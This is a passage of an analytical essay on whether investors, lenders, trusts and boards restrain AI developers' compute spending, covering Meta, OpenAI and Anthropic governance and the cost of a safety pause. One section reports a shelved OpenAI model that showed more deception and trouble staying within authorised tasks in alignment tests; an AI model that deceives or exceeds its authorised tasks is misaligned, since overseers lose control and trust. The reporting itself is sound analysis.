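Shareholders who cannot outvote managers can still sell their shares. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results on 21 October 2026, but closed down 7% the next day. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, attributes the fall to investors' growing worry about spending on data centres. Meta had just raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion, and said it expected "to continue investing aggressively".

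Investors also had to consider the $25 billion penalty and the new share class. Even if the penalty had been a complete surprise, it would have explained a fall of only about 1.7%, so most of the drop probably had other causes.

Meta set its spending range before its shares fell, so its plan for 2027, which it has not yet announced, will be a better test of whether the fall restrains its spending. Its free cash flow had already dropped to $784 million in the second quarter from $8.55 billion a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Meta Cash Flow Craters As Zuckerberg Doubles Down On AI Spending* (2026), but three months later Meta raised the bottom of its range.

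A lower share price does little to stop Meta from spending, because it has $82 billion in cash and securities. If Meta were worth $1.5 trillion and sold $20 billion of new shares at 7% below their value, the buyers would get shares worth about $21.5 billion, and existing shareholders would lose about $1.5 billion. This would be a one-time addition of 7.5% to the cost of the money, which might stop a doubtful project but not one that the chief executive considers essential.

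Alphabet reported its results a week later, and its shares then fell by about an eighth. It sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, so its managers have more reason than Meta's to care about the share price. But the share sales raised less than a quarter of what Alphabet spent on property and equipment in the same three months.

### OpenAI and funding in stages

Investors have much more power over a company that has to keep raising money. Suppose a project needs $10 billion now and another $20 billion in a year. The finished project is equally likely to be worth $50 billion or $10 billion, and nobody knows which until the first $10 billion has been spent. Ignoring interest, investors who commit all $30 billion at the start break even on average. If they can wait to see how the first stage goes before deciding whether to fund the second, they gain $5 billion on average, because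 half the time they avoid paying $20 billion for something worth $10 billion.

In a 1995 study of 794 young companies funded by venture capitalists, the economist Paul Gompers found that the investors checked more often on companies with few physical assets and heavy research spending. Managers at such companies can most easily waste money.

OpenAI's latest funding round is a large test of whether investors can check a company's spending. The company first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October 2026 it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

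Investors therefore cut the money by a third and the price by a tenth. Neither account mentions a matching cut in OpenAI's compute plans. The missing $10 billion equals about 12 weeks of the company's expected cash burn in 2026 and about 1% of the $856 billion that OpenAI planned in July to spend on compute by 2030. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion earlier in the year. It may have trimmed its plans without announcing it, or may yet do so, since only a few weeks have passed.

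Staged funding limits spending only if the company has not already committed the next stage's money. When a developer raises money for one year but signs computing contracts for ten, investors who refuse to provide more may lose what they have already put in.

Investors who hope to rent data centres to a lab also have less reason to ask it for restraint. The largest backers of the round were likely to be from the United Arab Emirates, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, though OpenAI would be free to decline.

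### Lenders and suppliers

A lender earns the same interest however well a data centre does and loses money if it fails, so lenders ought to be more cautious than shareholders. But their caution applies to the loan rather than to the whole project. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion of a data centre's $10 billion cost at 7%, to repay in equal instalments over five years. It owes about $1.95 billion a year and expects receipts of $2.5 billion, which could fall by a fifth and still cover the instalments. The lender can reasonably approve a project that costs shareholders $523 million, because the shareholders' $2 billion takes the first losses.

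Contracts and guarantees can leave the lender even less reason to examine demand. If a tenant has promised to pay rent whether or not it uses the building, the lender only needs to know that the tenant can pay. If the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt, as it does for most of the $35 billion that paid for Google chips for Anthropic, the lender relies on Broadcom. But Broadcom, the company best placed to refuse the deal, profits from the chips.

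Suppliers encourage spending more directly, by helping to finance it. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, said in November 2026 that it had all the money it needed for its current round of investment, some of it from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Equipment makers also financed their customers in the telecoms boom, and many of those carriers could not repay them.

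Lenders can still slow construction by asking owners to put in more of their own money. If they lend 80% of the cost, a builder with $20 billion can build $100 billion of data centres. If they lend only 60%, it can build $50 billion. Lenders usually tighten terms after bad news, so they add to the boom and then cut off good projects along with bad ones, much as debt payments do in the bad year Stulz describes. Tighter terms would also be slow to affect a builder like Oracle, which already has the money for its current projects.

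## Public benefit corporations, foundations and trusts

Shareholders and lenders object to spending that loses money. OpenAI and Anthropic also have overseers who are supposed to protect a public mission, and they might restrain spending on compute when investors do not. To do so, an overseer must see the budget before managers commit the money, have both the power and a reason to reject it, and keep its position afterwards.

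OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

### What Delaware law requires

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the company's charter. Anthropic describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

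The law does not set how much weight each interest should get. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have made. A judge is therefore unlikely to overturn a compute budget for balancing the interests badly.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, 2% of the company was worth about $28 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue, but it did not improve a suit's chance of success. Directors are also unlikely to have to pay damages under Delaware law for striking the wrong balance.

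People outside a public benefit corporation whom an AI accident might harm cannot sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest. Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in 2023 when it explained why it had also created a trust, writing that the legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement of the board's goals for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and how well the company has met them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires that. A company could comply without explaining how much compute it bought or why. Outsiders know the size of Anthropic's compute commitments because securities law required the company to disclose them when it sold shares to the public.

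### One budget and two directors

Suppose the managers of a public benefit corporation propose an extra compute budget that would cost shareholders $1 billion in net present value and give customers $2 billion of benefit they don't pay for. Two directors agree on those figures but disagree about safety.

Director A thinks the extra capability would raise the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Director B thinks the company is more careful than the rivals who would otherwise serve those customers, so the budget would lower the chance by 0.1 points.

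| Present value, $ billion | Director A | Director B |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | −1 | −1 |
| Benefit customers do not pay for | +2 | +2 |
| Change in expected harm to outsiders | −4 | +2 |
| Total | −3 | +3 |

A votes to cut the budget and B votes to approve it, and a court would probably accept either decision. If the budget instead earned shareholders $1 billion, A's total would still be −$1 billion, so A could reject a profitable project.

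B's vote matters more for overinvestment. Shareholders lose $1 billion, but B can defend the decision as a way of serving the mission. Anthropic used a similar argument in 2023, when it wrote that effective safety research depends on building frontier models. The argument may be right, but an executive who wants to run a bigger company can use it too. Outsiders have no reliable way to check a director's estimate of how likely a disaster is.

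### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The share structure in Anthropic's prospectus separates voting power from financial ownership more thoroughly than Alphabet's or Meta's supervoting shares do. The table draws on the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
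|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
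| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders' Class F share decides those three seats. The trust elects the other four, although Zinner notes that one of them needs an additional approval. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven founders can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

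Until then, Anthropic can sell any number of new shares without weakening the founders' control. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together the seven own about 10% of the company, and they would own about 2% after the donations. If they approved a contract that cost shareholders $10 billion, they would lose about $1 billion, including about $200 million on shares they plan to keep. The other $800 million or so would come from the shares they plan to give away, which should matter to them if they care about the recipients.

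The suppliers who profit when Anthropic buys more compute have no general vote, because Anthropic sold them Class N shares in November's private sale. Zinner notes that they instead have contractual rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment.

### What the trust can do about spending

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Of the five original trustees, who included the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, only Shah remained. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership might make it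 better at judging a budget. Bernanke, for example, studied early in his career why companies should delay irreversible investments when the future is uncertain.

The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew. They have no financial stake in Anthropic.

According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some material, such as confidential customer information. The company must also give them advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. A very large compute contract could fit the general description,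 but neither account lists one as requiring notice. Both accounts describe the rules as they stood before Anthropic went public.

Anthropic's trust does not appear to have a right to approve spending. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. It influences both mainly by choosing directors.

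Suppose Anthropic's managers want to sign a $50 billion compute contract that the trustees think is wasteful. The three directors elected by the founders' share vote in favour. The trust's four directors can block the contract only if they all vote against it, because if one sides with the managers, it passes by four votes to three. The trust can then remove that director, but Anthropic will already have signed the contract and may have to pay for capacity it does not use. Advance notice of a contract would therefore help the trust more than the power to remove directors afterwards.

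A vacant seat weakens the trust further. In early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to loops, which left the board with six directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest. Without such a conflict, he and the other two directors the trust had not chosen could have approved a contract over the objections of the three it had chosen.

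The board also has no control over much of the near-term budget. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about 60% of what the company raised in November.

### Overruling the trust

The founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Class E shares give employees a vote on only a few matters, presumably including this one. Mowshowitz adds that once enough founders leave, the trust will run Anthropic. The founders' share will have lapsed by then, so they won't have the votes to oppose it.

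Anthropic planned from the beginning to let stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it said that this would require a large supermajority, and that the required size would grow over time. The company argued that it was running an experiment and might need to correct a mistake. A critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

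If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust now include the executives whose budgets it might question and the employees who use the compute. An outside investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much could not outvote them, and would have to persuade the trustees or sell the shares.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

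The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has sold many new shares. But the foundation's control of the company does not depend on how many shares it owns. It appoints every director, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, and it can also remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states, so OpenAI negotiated the change with both of them. It agreed that on safety and security matters the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It also agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could demand precautions or stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

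The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though the chair can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers. Within a year, the foundation also had to have at least one other director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

These undertakings cover safety and releases, not spending on compute. Managers would probably call a new data centre a commercial decision, and the directors would then balance the mission against shareholders' interests as usual. A critic could reply that the data centre determines how capable the next model will be. If OpenAI's board accepted that argument, it would have to judge at least part of the company's compute budget by the mission alone.

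The committee can still affect the budget indirectly. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and the finished model will be worth $11 billion if OpenAI can release it and nothing if it cannot. A 10% chance that the committee will block the release lowers the model's expected value to $9.9 billion, which is less than the run costs, so a profit-seeking company should cancel the run. The committee has this effect only if managers believe that it would use its power.

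Nearly every director of OpenAI's foundation also sits on the company's board, according to Gioino. They can see the whole budget, but in reviewing it for the foundation they would mostly be reviewing their own decision. The attorneys general are more independent and can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. Private critics have had less success. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, an early donor who had sued OpenAI.

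### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor could outvote them.

Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

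By the following Wednesday, the company had announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

The directors lost even though they still had their formal powers. OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, and Microsoft could offer them the same work with the computers they already used. A board that refused a large compute budget might face the same threat of staff leaving if the chief executive said the company could not succeed without that budget.

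The episode is an imperfect test of a mission-minded board, however. The directors barely explained their decision, which made it hard to support them. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part, but a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Staff are also less likely to revolt over a smaller data centre than over the loss of a chief executive they admire, and a board can cut a budget quietly.

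If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting, so they might not need to threaten to leave, as Altman's supporters had to at OpenAI.

### Reasons to refuse

The table gives a judgement of how each body would fare if it opposed a very large compute budget in late 2026.

| Body | Does it see the budget? | Can it refuse it? | Does it have reason to? | Could it survive refusing? |
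|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Partly, by asking and through its directors | Only if all four of its directors agree | Little on cost alone, more on safety | Only if founders and employees do not unite against it |
| Anthropic's founders | Yes, since several run the company | Yes in practice, as managers | Little, since the plan is theirs | Yes |
| OpenAI's foundation | Yes, through shared directors | Yes, by replacing the board | Mixed | Doubtful after 2023 |
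| OpenAI's safety committee | Partly, through its chair | No, but it can stop releases | On safety grounds only | Unclear, though the attorneys general may help |

The trustees are unlikely to object to waste because they are independent and gain nothing if Anthropic saves $10 billion. They could object, since the trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, but Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to focus on issues such as whether managers test models carefully for catastrophic risks. If they opposed a compute contract, it would probably be because they thought the extra capability was dangerous.

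The OpenAI Foundation has more reason to care about waste, because it owns 26% of the company's shares and would lose $2.6 billion on a project that cost shareholders $10 billion. But it also holds a warrant that pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. The warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor risky projects, because it benefits from a small chance of enormous success and loses little on the warrant if the company does badly. A steady company that covers its cost of capital every year might never reach that price.

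### Legal scholars on mission guardians

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter criticise arrangements that let self-appointed "mission guardians" override investors. They find only one precedent outside AI. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.

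In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. Several American states sold Unilever investments in response, and the company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Some of that fall had other causes, including Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer health business. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel, against the directors' wishes, and it later spun off its ice cream business.

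Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who removed Altman lost their seats, he got his job back, and several researchers who worried about safety left. Fried and Reiter also note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not set up guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. But two founders' choices are weak evidence, since investors may have had a say in how those companies were structured.

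Before Anthropic went public, Gioino reported Fried's view that its arrangement was better because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried, whose main worry is that guardians will harm investors, expected that threat to keep the trustees from going too far. The earlier essay on the trust's powerlessness criticised the same feature. Its main worry is that investors will override the trustees, leaving them unable to protect the mission.

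Fried also argues that getting the trust's agreement can slow decisions in a fast-moving business. A delay of a few months could be useful before Anthropic signs a contract it cannot cancel, unless a rival took the capacity first.

John Morley of Yale Law School and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman defend Anthropic's trust as a careful attempt to combine profit with a public mission. They note that the trustees must consult the company on some matters, and that long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce the trust's terms. They helped design the trust as the company's outside counsel, so their account is more reliable on how it operates than on how well it will work.

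Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider people other than shareholders. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but made very little use of their power to protect anyone else.

This is strong evidence that a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests will not change much by itself. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's trust, because shareholders elected the directors in that study, while the trust elects most of Anthropic's. In November 2026 Tallarita discussed Anthropic's prospectus with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Their topics included what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

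An article on LexBlog puts more weight on leaders than on legal structure. When the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies in February 2026, OpenAI had more elaborate protections for its mission but did not visibly resist. Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk, which the article attributes to its leader's conviction. Conviction is less likely to restrain spending on compute, because Anthropic's leaders believe their mission requires staying at the frontier.

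## When restraint in spending also makes AI safer

A board or lender that cut an AI developer's compute budget might save shareholders money without making anyone safer. The claim that financial restraint also reduces the danger from AI rests on five premises:

1. More compute makes AI systems more capable sooner.
2. Faster progress raises the risk of disaster.
3. Investors' cuts fall on training frontier models and not on safety work.
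4. Rivals do not fill the gap.
5. The people imposing restraint do not also demand earlier releases.

### Compute, speed and risk

Developers use compute to serve customers, to train the models they sell, and to run experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve customers. Only a small part of the rest paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Cutting compute spending can therefore slow progress even if every planned training run goes ahead, because researchers test fewer ideas.

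But progress also depends on researchers finding ways to do more with the same chips. If, for illustration, the speed of progress rose with the square root of research compute, halving that compute would slow progress by about 29%, and cutting it by a quarter would slow progress by about 13%. Progress may depend more on compute as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips can run extra AI researchers.

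People usually argue that rapid AI development is dangerous because safety work takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. But he also thinks the risk depends on how developers build AI, including how carefully they train and test it. A careless developer with a small budget could be more dangerous than a careful one with a large budget.

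The timing of a slowdown also matters. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extra time is most useful late in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems carry out AI research and rapidly improve their successors. Moving too fast is more dangerous at that point, and the systems are capable enough to help with safety work. Investors are unlikely to impose restraint then, because they cut funding when AI disappoints them and will probably be most generous when a developer's systems are improving fastest.

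### Where investors' cuts would fall

Anthropic gives the best current figures for how a developer divides its compute. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of its compute spending went to research and development and the rest to serving customers. However, the figures do not separate experiments from training, or safety research from capabilities work.

Investors who want revenue would probably protect the 20% of compute that serves customers. If they cut total compute by a fifth, research would then shrink by a quarter. This supports the idea that cuts would fall on the work that makes AI more capable, but they could also fall on safety work.

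Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 20 to serve customers, 75 to make its models more capable and 5 for safety research. At this rate it will reach the next level of capability in 12 months. The table applies the square-root rule to three ways of cutting 20 units.

| | Capability compute | Safety compute | Months to the next level | Safety compute used by then (unit-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
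| No cut | 75 | 5 | 12.0 | 60 |
| Research cut evenly | 56.25 | 3.75 | 13.9 | 52 |
| Safety cut first | 60 | 0 | 13.4 | 0 |
| Safety protected | 55 | 5 | 14.0 | 70 |

An even cut gives safety researchers two more months but less total compute, because their budget falls by 25% while progress slows by only 13%. The cut makes AI safer if they mainly need time to think and to watch how systems behave, but more dangerous if they mainly need to run experiments. Protecting the safety budget helps in either case, and it delays the next level by only a few days more than an even cut.

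Investors have little reason to insist on that protection. The June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unrestricted use of its models with the weakening of its written safety policy. Through the refusal, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and gained a reputation for being trustworthy. It weakened its safety policy, and the ratings organisation SaferAI lowered its risk-management score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, but its valuation kept rising. The essay concludes that markets reward visible safety, and that decisions about training are mostly invisible. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that investors might have ignored almost any rating, but nothing in the episode suggests that they would defend a safety budget.

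### Whether rivals would fill the gap

In the earlier contest between four firms, the other three offset nearly 60% of one firm's spending cut. Developers say they face the same problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

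It is convenient for a company to believe that rivals will replace any spending it cuts, since this excuses it from acting first. The belief is probably true while chips are scarce, because a rival can buy whatever capacity one developer gives up. Total spending is more likely to fall if investors lose confidence in every developer at once. Even then, Alphabet and Meta could keep building with cash from their other businesses, so a fall in AI shares would slow OpenAI and Anthropic first and shift the lead to companies that depend less on investors.

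### OpenAI's revenue memo

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo about preparing for the company's IPO, which it expects in 2027. According to Bloomberg's account, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, "time-discounted revenue" replaced weekly users as OpenAI's most important measure. Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan most projects over about six months because "two years is an eternity in AI".

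According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), time-discounted revenue means expected future revenue converted to its value today. The calculation resembles net present value but leaves out costs, so a project that brings in $1 billion and costs $2 billion still scores positively. Brockman partly makes up for this by asking for efficiency, since using less compute on one task frees compute for another that earns revenue. A developer could still raise its time-discounted revenue by overinvesting, so the measure is not capital discipline in the sense used here.

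Discounting does not by itself produce a six-month horizon either. Suppose one project brings in $1 billion in six months and another brings in $1.3 billion in two years. At a 10% discount rate they are worth about $0.95 billion and $1.07 billion, so staff should choose the slower one. The faster project is worth more only if the rate is above about 19%. Telling staff to plan around six months therefore favours quick results more than the measure does.

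Suppose a finished model will earn $1 billion a month for a year, until a rival's better model replaces it. If OpenAI holds it back for three months of extra safety tests, it loses $3 billion of that $12 billion. If every developer had to wait three months, the rival's model would also arrive three months later. OpenAI would then earn the same $12 billion three months late, which costs about $0.3 billion at a 10% annual discount rate. Most of the pressure to release early comes from rivals, and a revenue target puts that pressure on the people who decide whether a model needs more testing.

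The memo is evidence against the premise that financial restraint comes without demands for speed. OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target and its funding round had shrunk, and its managers shortened their horizon without investors having to ask. However, the published passages do not mention release dates or safety tests, and Brockman also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). A company that moves compute from research to paying customers may also build its next model more slowly, but Brockman called frontier reasoning models "the most important foundation of two-year revenue", which would probably limit that effect.

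Earlier in the autumn, Sam Altman had seen a possible conflict between going public and safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports that he told staff progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for a while. He also had a commercial reason to wait, because Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI risked a lower price.

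A company can prepare investors for delays before they buy shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder who has read that has less right to complain if the company holds a model back. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic says it will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

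### The cash that pays for a pause

Jensen wanted to take spare cash away from managers so that they could not waste it. This kind of capital discipline conflicts with safety when a developer stops training new models for safety reasons, because it would need that cash to pay its suppliers while customers left for newer models.

Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, which would nearly cover those commitments but leave nothing for salaries and other costs. Salaries and other costs probably come to about $2.3 billion a month, based on the company's 11% adjusted operating margin and assuming it still earns about $2.07 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the second quarter.

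If Anthropic paused and its revenue held steady, it would use about $2.6 billion of cash a month. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, for a total of $248 billion. Its contracts become more expensive after the first year, with the rest of the $452 billion due by the end of 2030 averaging about $9.8 billion a month.

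| Revenue during the pause | Cash used in the first year | Months the cash lasts without the listing | Months the cash lasts with the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $5.6 billion a month | $31 billion | 27 | 45 |
| Falls by half at once | $65 billion | 19 | 32 |
| Falls to zero at once | $98 billion | 15 | 24 |

These estimates are rough because they leave out interest income, new borrowing and any attempt to renegotiate contracts or rent out unused capacity, all of which would make the cash last longer. They also assume that Anthropic's other costs stay the same, although they have probably been rising.

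*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* warned in June that Anthropic's compute contracts would leave it facing any interruption with "a balance sheet with no slack". That is no longer true after the listing. Anthropic could now pay for a one-year pause even if it lost all its revenue on the first day.

Shareholders would lose much more than the cash. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion. If a pause delayed all its future profits by a year and changed nothing else, the company would be worth about $127 billion less at a 10% cost of capital. The loss would be larger if rivals kept its customers afterwards. The obstacle to a pause is therefore Anthropic's willingness. The founders control the shareholder vote, so other investors could not easily stop them from pausing.

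A shareholder who feared overinvestment might want Anthropic to hand back the $117 billion. If revenue halved, returning the money would shorten the longest possible pause from 32 months to 19. But managers who keep the money may not save it for a pause. Anthropic plans to use it for general corporate purposes, including compute. Signing another contract costing $3 billion a month from the second year would not change its spending today, but it would shorten the 32-month pause to about 27 months.

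Some of a developer's financial slack would also disappear in a pause. AMD's promised $5 billion, for example, was to arrive only as Anthropic installed AMD's chips, and a company that had stopped expanding might not reach those milestones. The listing turned half of AMD's commitment, and $10 billion that Google had offered with conditions, into cash that Anthropic already has and could use during a pause.

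### Three tests of restraint

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Reuters was relaying, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

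That autumn OpenAI was seeking $20 billion to $30 billion from investors and using up cash at a rate of $45 billion a year, so needing money did not by itself determine whether it would hold back a model. OpenAI later wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But it announced a newer model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in mid-November, so the wait was short. Holding back a model that is ready for testing is also an easier decision than not training the next one, because the developer has already spent most of the money on it.

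Anthropic's case concerned training as well as release. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safety requirements that became stricter as models became more capable. The policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safeguards fell behind. It also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the pause commitment with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that it called nonbinding.

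Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The research group GovAI largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and it preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. It also warned that other developers that had copied Anthropic's policy might now copy the retreat.

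*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives more weight to financial pressure. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors who paid that price expected fast growth. But the company's valuation had been rising for years, so a policy change at any point in those years would have coincided with a higher valuation. Kaplan's reason, fear of rivals, is enough to explain the decision and is an example of the spending-race problem. The financial explanation could also be right, since fear of disappointing investors would have led Anthropic to the same decision.

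The oldest case is about OpenAI's safety budget. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People who knew the team told Fortune that it never came close to getting its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI closed the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. It published no figures for the compute the team had received.

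Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of compute would have shrunk, because the 20% applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the four years, the team would have received 20 units, or 2% of the total. Nobody outside the company could check how much compute it had secured or how much it used.

### Designs that aim at safety directly

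If general spending cuts are a poor way to make AI safer, the contracts, budgets and laws that control compute could include safety conditions.

A developer could sign contracts that it can cancel, as Anthropic did with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. With 30 months left, stopping on 90 days' notice would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, compared with $37.5 billion if it had to pay for the full term. The parties presumably agreed to this for commercial reasons, not for safety. Suppliers would probably charge more for such contracts because they carry the risk of empty data centres. A 10% premium on this one would be $1.5 billion a year. SpaceX can also cancel, and it can rent the chips to another developer, so the clause makes a pause cheaper for one company without reducing the industry's compute.

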